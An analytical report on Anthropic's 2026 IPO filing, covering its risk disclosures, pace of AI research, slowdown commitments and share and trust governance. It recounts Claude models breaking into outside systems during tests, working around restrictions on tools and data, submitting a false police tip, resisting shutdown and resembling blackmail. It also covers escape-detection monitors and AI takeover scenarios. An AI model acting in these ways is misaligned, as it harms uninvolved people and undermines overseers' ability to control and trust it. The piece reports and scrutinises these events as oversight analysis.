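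Anthropic often puts warnings and disclosures of past incidents side by side. It writes, for example, that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The table separates them, using passages from the public filing that ABC News, Mills and Nolan report.

| Subject | What Anthropic reports as fact | What it presents as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns | Advanced AI poses catastrophic or existential risks |
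| Self-preservation | AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown | Autonomous systems take harmful actions at scale |
| Weapons | Its most capable models have shown capabilities that could help weapon-makers | Misuse in biology and other fields does greater harm than cyberattacks have |
| Safeguards | People or models have got around them | They fail or get circumvented again |
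| Measuring alignment | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques | The company's ability to measure alignment declines |
| Intrusions | Four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems | More serious incidents follow as models gain autonomy |

The only fact given about extinction is that people are worried about it, and an accurate account of their worry is not evidence that they are right. The other rows contain facts about Claude or Anthropic's own defences, which deserve more attention than the dramatic phrase that made the headlines.

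In September Reuters paraphrased the draft as warning that Anthropic's models *could* show self-preserving behaviour. A month later Mills reported, from the public filing, that models including Anthropic's *have* shown it. The difference is easy to miss, but the second version is much stronger evidence about Claude. Either the company changed its text or the reporters summarised similar text differently.

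### The intrusions during tests

The most serious events Mills reports from the filing are the four intrusions, which happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. In one, the model gained administrator access to a real system, changed its settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic told investors that it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

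Anthropic had given a fuller account seven weeks earlier in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to released models, as is standard in tests of this kind. By this account, Claude was doing roughly what the testers asked, against targets it had been told were not real.

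Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the incidents. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. The search had missed a batch of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. That batch contained a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

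The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

A search on that scale is somewhat reassuring, but Claude did the reviewing, and Anthropic warns investors that a misaligned model could undermine the safety work it performs. Although nothing suggests that this happened here, anyone who takes the warning seriously should want someone outside the company to check a sample of the transcripts without relying on Claude.

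According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute left internet access on deliberately, as was its standard practice at the time, rather than through a configuration error. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

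AISI reported the behaviour on August 4. Anthropic published its own assessment on October 23, three days before the S-1. Mills doesn't list these tests among the filing's disclosures, but a short news article is weak evidence that such a long filing omits them.

Commentators can reasonably disagree about what these incidents reveal. In a post about Anthropic the day before his S-1 notes, Mowshowitz says that if AI safety mainly requires care and excellent operations, the company has some poor operations to fix and can probably fix them, but if the problems go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone".

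The four intrusions fit the first description fairly well, because someone connected a test environment wrongly and better engineering can prevent a repeat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such measure, an automatic monitor that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also checked recent internal tests of unreleased models and found more configuration errors that the models had used, but no compromise of an outside system.

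The AISI runs are harder to blame on poor operations. The testers had set up the internet connection as they intended, and Mythos 5 still went outside the exercise in a fifth of the runs. An engineer can close the connection, but customers will want a model that stays within its task while online.

### The October 9 report and the false police tip

Seventeen days before the filing, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases from tests and from the company's everyday use of Claude. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but it named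 no organisations in the report, partly at their request.

The Philadelphia police identified themselves as one of the organisations affected. They said that on July 18 an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation, ABC News reports. An October article in Fortune identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. The tip went to a police website on unsolved murders and was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Mills doesn't include the tip among the incidents disclosed in the S-1, so the police and the October 9 report are better sources for it than the filing.

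Anthropic judged that all these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the intrusions it had already reported. That is a fair description of the damage, but the false tip did little harm because it ended up as spam, and Claude deserves no credit for that. If a detective had believed the tip, they could have lost days of work or questioned an innocent person. In judging whether a model is safe, what it was willing to do matters more than whether the recipient ignored the tip.

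The October report also makes Anthropic's reassurance to investors less comforting. The finding that the models had not tried to evade oversight concerned the four intrusions, and in some of the October cases Claude worked around a restriction. Anthropic could fairly insist that getting around a limit on a web tool is different from hiding from a supervisor, but in both cases a model treats a control as an obstacle to finishing its task.

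The two documents differ partly because they have different purposes. Anthropic publishes reports like the October one voluntarily, in addition to the documents that accompany each new model and the risk reports it issues every three to six months. It can include small incidents and explain what they suggest about a model's behaviour. It also decides what to leave out, and Section 11 doesn't apply to these reports.

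Anthropic has to disclose in the S-1 what is material to shareholders. A false tip marked as spam costs a company worth over a trillion dollars almost nothing, so its lawyers could reasonably have considered it immaterial. But someone trying to find out how Claude behaves when nobody is watching closely would learn more from the tip than from another page about hypothetical disasters.

Large incidents are material to Anthropic even when another company's AI causes them. In a passage that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns about "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI". For example, an OpenAI model had recently breached a database belonging to Australia's health system.

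*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations after the October cases. AISI has also stopped leaving internet access on by default in its hacking tests. These precautions are sensible and protect outsiders who never agreed to join an experiment. They may also make testing less informative, because customers use Claude with the internet connected and a model without access has one more clue that it is being tested.

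## The plan to automate AI research, and the conditions for slowing down

Anthropic uses Claude to help build the next Claude. It tells investors that using AI this way "has already been accelerating our research and development" (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Shipping eight times as much code doesn't mean AI improves eight times as fast, so Anthropic's statements to investors about its rate of progress matter more than these figures.

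Anthropic revised that account twice in about two weeks. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that it had "in the past not identified" one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that speeds up AI research. On November 10 it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" and deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

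The policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't seem close to that. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce further acceleration. Anthropic may count an expected doubling as well as an observed one, and its November determination relies on what it expects from future models.

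Outsiders can check only part of this. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, the non-profit evaluator, saw the unredacted version and calculated that the company's figures implied 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had passed a factor of two by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in any such measurement. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models, and the November determination rests on that kind of evidence.

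### Is "closing the loop" the business plan?

In notes written before either amendment, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* uses "Closing the loop" as the name for a future stage, dated "20XX?", in which AI agents build and train models themselves and Claude continuously improves Claude. The essay places the company one stage earlier, with agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents.

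If closing the loop means taking people out of the process, the November 2 amendment counts against Mowshowitz's reading. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, translates a passage in which Anthropic says it does not intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to keep people in charge of the work. The passage is only a statement of intent, and how much it rules out depends on what counts as effective supervision.

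Mowshowitz's reading is better supported if the phrase means automating as much research as possible while people supervise. Anthropic already does that and expects to do more. Calling it the *core* plan is still his inference. The passages that Zinner and 凤凰网 reproduce describe faster research mainly as a source of danger, and neither presents it as the way the company will make money.

The warning about rivals is easier to believe, because Anthropic's revenue depends on a steady supply of new models. If OpenAI automated its research and Anthropic did not, Anthropic's models would presumably fall behind within a few releases. Companies often warn investors that they may lose to competitors, so the warning is weak evidence of how eager Anthropic is to automate, though it suggests that the company would find it very hard to stop.

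凤凰网 mentions the sceptical view that a company selling shares might want investors to think it is about to have an AI that improves itself. METR's calculation is some evidence against this, since METR was not selling shares and thought the public report *understated* the acceleration.

### Why recursive self-improvement is frightening

Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, without causing alarm. At the other extreme, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

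The danger increases well before that point, because people can review only so much work. If engineers produce eight times as much code and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has to read eight times as much, read less carefully, or have another AI read it. Anthropic says in the filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which could become hard for any group of people to understand and control.

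Faster progress also leaves less time to find faults before they matter. Anthropic took seven months to find one of Claude's intrusions. At double the old pace, a delay that long would allow what used to be fourteen months of progress, perhaps including another generation of models trained partly with the help of the faulty one. Commentators worry most about a model that spreads a flaw deliberately, but a hidden flaw can also spread this way without any model intending it.

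The first company or government to automate AI research could also gain a great deal of power. Suppose two companies progress at the same rate and one is two months ahead. The leader reaches the point where AI doubles its pace, and by the time its rival gets there two months later, the leader has made four months' worth of progress at the old pace. The rival is still two months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled, and it grows again with each further acceleration. The leader could end up with capabilities that nobody else can match before lawmakers have held a hearing about them.

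These arguments depend on the assumption that AI speeds up capability research more than checking. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, and Claude already does some of Anthropic's safety research. But it is much easier to tell that a program runs faster than to tell whether a model has become more honest or has only learned to look honest.

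### The case for going ahead

Amodei gives his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. With the right choices, he writes, "we can make [the risks] very small". He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

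That last promise is hard to rely on, because Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind. Hubinger admitted in September that there was no plan for aligning superintelligence, and evidently that was not enough. Amodei can answer that researchers may find a plan before superintelligence arrives, but then his confidence depends on unfinished research.

Mowshowitz replied two days later in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks Amodei has to believe that excellent operations and moderate caution will be enough, and complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but disagrees with Amodei about much stronger ones.

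Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, objects more specifically in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The United States would therefore need an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed, Lifland would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

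The argument about authoritarian states is also insufficient, because it gives American companies a reason to stay ahead of Chinese ones but doesn't explain why Anthropic has to keep up with OpenAI. Amodei partly accepts this, since by Mowshowitz's account he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The remaining obstacle is getting the American companies to slow down together.

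### What Anthropic will do without its rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026. The current version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework. It put three revised versions into effect between late April and early July. The July version was still current on December 2, so the change Anthropic was considering to keep people in charge had not yet appeared in the policy.

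If the policy's threshold for faster AI research is met, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to check the records for suspicious behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and reports that outsiders review. None of the plans that Zinner describes would require it to stop.

The June essay appeared three days after Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft S-1. According to Scientific American, the company floated a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, and said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. By that account, Fortune overstated the proposal when it described the essay as urging an industrywide pause. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley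 University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Amodei's later statements fit Giansiracusa's doubt about a pause, but not his view that Amodei wants to continue at "full speed".

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave the idea its name. He proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with almost as much access as an employee. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators even if its rivals did not.

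Anthropic kept that commitment quickly, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR's dispute with the August risk report suggests the uses and limits of this kind of access. METR could tell the public that the true figure was closer to two than the published account implied, but it could not publish the forecasts. Evaluators also can't slow anything down unless someone acts on their warnings.

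Anthropic went a little further on November 30, saying it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment. He recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted the gap between the two waiting periods as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company. Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to at least January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and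 improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

A law or agreement that limits capability also needs an agreed way to measure it. OpenAI's leaders had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Publishing this did not commit Anthropic to anything.

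| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic does this alone |
| Fourteen-day wait before a new model helps with capability research | Anthropic does this alone, as an experiment |
| Pretraining delay until at least January | Anthropic did this alone and may extend it |
| Keeping people in charge of building frontier models | Stated intention, with a policy change under consideration |
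| Stricter measures that the scaling policy recommends for the industry | Anthropic won't commit to these alone |
| Global slowdown or pause | Depends on the other leading laboratories and on verification |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposal for legislation |
| Common measure of capability | Offer to work with others |

Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would accept the evaluators but would not limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own. That was a fair summary in October, but it needed a small correction a month later because Anthropic had taken two steps alone. Every step that would slow AI by more than a few weeks still depends on other companies or on a law.

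Lifland's group estimated that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. The pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. All of these figures are medians from very wide ranges.

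In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simpler calculation. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days make 84 days. This is more generous than Lifland's estimate, since the company would actually keep working with its older models, but Häggström still finds it far too short. He also thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally. Amodei would reject the premise, but anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of the risk can't easily dismiss the objection.

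### How much time a lead would buy

Some commentators think Anthropic plans instead to slow down near the end of the race. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer CA23, infers this plan from the company's behaviour. On this account, Anthropic would race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead over its rivals to do alignment research. It would then finish the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves AI) and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Amodei, however, denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

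CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed but first defends it. It argues that permanently protecting humanity from extinction is very hard, and that this is one of the few fully laid-out plans for doing so. It also says that Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways, that Anthropic's revenue gives it political influence, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 adds that the strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible, which is an odd defence because the pause for alignment research would then be unnecessary. It also argues that people today are not especially moral, which might be a reason for Anthropic to accumulate power. This seems more likely to alarm readers than reassure them, because the same criticism applies to the people at Anthropic.

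CA23's most practical objection is that Anthropic probably won't have much of a lead to give up, perhaps less than a month. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Both are rough guesses, and the difference between less than a month and a few months matters a lot.

Suppose Anthropic stops when it is one month ahead. If its nearest rival carries on at the same speed, the pause can last one month before Anthropic loses its lead. But the rival will have AI researchers too. If they have doubled its speed, it catches up in two weeks. Anthropic can use its own AI to speed up the safety work, which makes those two weeks more productive. Roughly, then:

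useful time = lead × (speed-up of safety research ÷ speed-up of the nearest rival)

Here the lead means the time the rival would need to catch up at its old speed, and its value is the amount of safety research that can be done before the rival catches up, measured in months of work at the old pace. If AI doubles the speed of both the rival and safety research, the one-month lead is worth one month of research. If the rival's speed doubles but safety research becomes only 1.5 times as fast, because people still have to judge the results, the lead is worth about three weeks. If someone steals the model's weights, the lead may be worth nothing.

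The usefulness of three weeks depends on how much work remains. It could be plenty for fixing a known fault in one model, but it makes almost no difference if the remaining problems take years, as Lifland believes. For someone who has no idea how long the work will take and considers any duration from zero to five years equally likely, one month of research gives less than a 2% chance of finishing in time, and six months gives 10%. A longer lead helps, but on these assumptions even an implausibly long one usually isn't enough.

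Racing for the lead can also leave the world with less time. If Anthropic gains a month over its rivals, but the race brings dangerous AI forward by three months for everyone, the world has lost two months overall. The strategy can still make sense if late months are worth much more than early ones. They might be, because researchers could then use far better tools to study the systems that worry them. This seems to be the main reason to save a pause for the end, and it is weaker if the last stretch takes only weeks.

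Slowing down earlier uses up the same lead. By Lifland's estimates, the 14-day wait would set Anthropic back two to four weeks in all if its rivals didn't copy it, which is about as long as CA23 thinks the company's lead is. Amodei called the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If the delay put Anthropic six weeks behind where it would have been, it has already used up more than the whole lead CA23 estimates. If it set Anthropic back only days, as Lifland believes, Anthropic has kept its lead but slowed down very little.

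All of this assumes that the rivals keep going. In November, commentators debated whether a company should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a strategy they called SURA. Scott Alexander opposed making it the main demand, though he supports a global pause. Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, but he acknowledged that the two camps differ less in practice than they appear to.

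*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, defends a version of a unilateral pause that a commercial company might find easier to accept. Irving proposes that a laboratory stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if others don't pause in response. Irving doubts that companies would more readily promise to pause if others do, because each would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were going to do.

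A trial pause of this kind would do Anthropic limited harm. The company would still have products to sell, though it would also still owe its suppliers for computing power. If it stopped for two weeks and nobody joined, it would lose about two weeks of its lead. That is at least half of the lead by CA23's estimate, but a fairly small part if Anthropic is a few months ahead.

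## The share classes and who can overrule whom

A pause like the one Irving proposes would need someone at Anthropic with the authority to order it and maintain it while rivals carried on. The S-1 is good evidence of who has that authority, but much weaker evidence of how they would use it in a crisis.

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. The table combines the cover page of the S-1 with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

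| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | General shareholder matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has the only share | Electing and removing a majority of the board | None |
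| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has the only share | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |

Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic and supply much of its computing power, but their Class N shares give them no say in ordinary shareholder votes. When a holder sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally becomes a Class A share, which the buyer can vote.

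Employees hold stock that carries votes but no economic rights. They lose it if they go to work for a rival, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

Founder control is common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That helps explain why buyers accepted Anthropic's terms, though investors are probably most willing to accept founder control at companies they already expect to do well. Anthropic's trust is unusual. The founders can elect only the directors that the trust does not, whereas Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect Meta's whole board.

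### What outside shareholders could do together

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. It carries however many make up 50.1% of the total:

votes of the Class F share = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × all other votes ≈ 1.004 × all other votes

Selling stock never dilutes the founders' majority, because the votes of their single Class F share grow as Anthropic issues other shares. If all the other shares had 10 billion votes between them (an illustrative number), the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then sold 2 billion more Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 12.05 billion.

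The co-founders' real majority is larger, because each of the seven also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, those shares carry about 1.68 billion votes, which would bring the co-founders' total in the first example to 58%. Small shareholders also often don't vote. If a fifth of the other votes weren't cast, the Class F share alone would account for almost 56% of the votes cast.

If every outside shareholder voted for Anthropic to stop training larger models, they would still lose. They would also lose if they all voted to cut safety testing and release models faster. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. They could not elect a single director against the founders' wishes.

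Outside shareholders' votes would matter if the co-founders were deadlocked. The co-founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC, and a majority of them decides how to vote it. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A votes, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. A 55–45 split among Class A holders would then produce a 55–45 result overall, though the founders' own Class A shares would presumably count towards that split.

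Delaware law also gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on some changes to its own rights. Otherwise, outside shareholders who disagree with the founders can sell their shares. A falling share price would hurt employees and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money, so it could pressure the founders without giving anyone the power to overrule them.

### What the trust can do

A public benefit corporation may put the public ahead of profit, but its shareholders normally choose the directors who make that decision. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explained that it wanted directors to be accountable to someone else as well. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones.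 The trust now elects four of seven directors.

The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

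The trust's power is almost entirely over appointments. Its share carries no vote on general shareholder matters, and Popular AI notes that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust has no formal role in deciding whether Claude answers a question about viruses or in setting the alignment research budget.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The trust probably does this through the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), posted on LessWrong on October 7 by the pseudonymous writer loops, explains that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares, presumably so that the trust's directors had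 time to object.

Those directors didn't have a working majority in early October because the trust had left one of its four seats empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. It had filled the others with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug maker Novartis. The preferred shareholders (investors from earlier funding rounds) had elected the other three directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. If the board split three against three, Dario Amodei could break the tie as chief executive and a director, provided that he had no conflict of interest. loops adds in a footnote that the trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat".

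The offering also ended outside investors' guaranteed seat on the board. Preferred shareholders elected one director before the offering, but after it the holder of the Class F share decides the election of every director the trust does not appoint.

### How founders and employees could overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders will largely run Anthropic "indefinitely" and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's board majority depends on their not doing so.

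When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that would let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the percentages required. For the next three years, safety commentators wondered whether Amazon, Google and other investors could remove the trust if it became inconvenient.

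loops looked for the mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation, which is public, and did not find it. The certificate allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed and several classes of shareholders approved by a supermajority. loops reasoned that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret. A separate voting agreement, also secret, might have limited whom the trust could appoint. loops asked Anthropic to publish both.

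Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published the trust agreement with the S-1. Rijo lists trust and founder agreements as numbers 99.1 and 99.2 among the 33 exhibits. The disclosure is an improvement because anyone can now check the terms that outsiders had been guessing at.

The employees' part in an override probably comes through their Class E stock. A Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, published in Business Standard as *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), described a planned class of employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on specified protections. Those descriptions are consistent with a rule that the founders and the employees must both approve a change to the trust, but that rule is an inference. Mowshowitz's summary of his conclusions does not give a percentage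 for the employees' vote or name the events that would allow an override. Those terms would most likely be in the trust agreement.

The percentage may matter less than it seems. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Requiring 90% of staff to agree before the board could be overruled would not have protected it. Anthropic employees who opposed a board decision as strongly might not need to threaten to leave, because they would have a vote.

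How quickly the founders and employees could remove the trust's directors matters more. If removal took an afternoon, the trust could do almost nothing they opposed, but if it took months, the directors could hold back a model in the meantime and explain their reasons in public. That delay would be longer than any pause Anthropic has imposed on itself.

If the founders need the employees' consent to override the trust, employees could also block the override by refusing, provided enough of them trusted the directors' judgment about a dangerous model. The outcome would then depend on what employees think at the time, and most of them own stock that would fall in price if the company stopped releasing models.

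The new arrangement appears to have moved the power to overrule the trust from shareholders in general to people who work at Anthropic. This should reassure commentators who worried mainly about Amazon and Google more than those who worried about the founders.

Some corporate lawyers have the opposite worry, that nobody will be able to remove the guardians of a company's mission. Unilever accepted an independent board when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Fortune (2026) quotes Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School as saying that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", however much they damaged Unilever. An override addresses this objection, but it gives the power of removal to the founders and employees, while Fried was concerned about the owners.

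### A good-governance body

Mowshowitz's other conclusion about the trust is that it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic describes the trustees in the S-1 as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October the trust had four members and one vacancy:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
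- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won a Nobel Prize for his research on banks and financial crises. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in July.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security.

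The four people on this list clearly cover three of the four kinds of expertise. AI safety, which Anthropic names first, is missing, because none of them built a career on keeping advanced AI under control.

The first five trustees included an alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He left in 2024 to work for the US government. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Anthropic's main rival now has a prominent alignment researcher in the kind of role that is vacant on Anthropic's trust.

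The trust's defenders can reply that its job is to choose directors, and that people who have run large institutions may do this better than researchers. Bernanke has made decisions in a crisis with bad information. Five days before the filing, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the appointment of Stubbs, who presumably has experience judging secret technical work. The trustees can also ask experts for advice.

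That reply would be more convincing if the directors they chose had the missing expertise. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run or helped run very large companies, and Narasimhan's industry has to prove its products are safe before selling them, which is useful experience. But if Anthropic's safety team told the board that a model might be hiding its objectives, and management disagreed, neither the trust's directors nor the trustees above them could easily judge the evidence. They would depend on METR and other outsiders, or on the managers they are supposed to oversee.

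### What happens as founders leave

The Founder LLC's initial members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. While all seven remain, four of them must agree on how to vote the Class F share, so the Amodei siblings need at least two others.

Control becomes more concentrated as members leave, because the share keeps its 50.1% and fewer people decide how to use it. With five members left, three would form a majority. With three left, two would, and they could be brother and sister.

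The Class F share disappears once the LLC has included fewer than three of the founders for 90 days. That would require five of the seven to leave, which could take decades.

Holders of Class A stock would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, and would decide other general matters by ordinary vote. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would keep its four seats. Mowshowitz infers that the trust will run Anthropic from then on. He seems right about the board, but public shareholders would gain real power over matters such as mergers.

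### The founders' pledges

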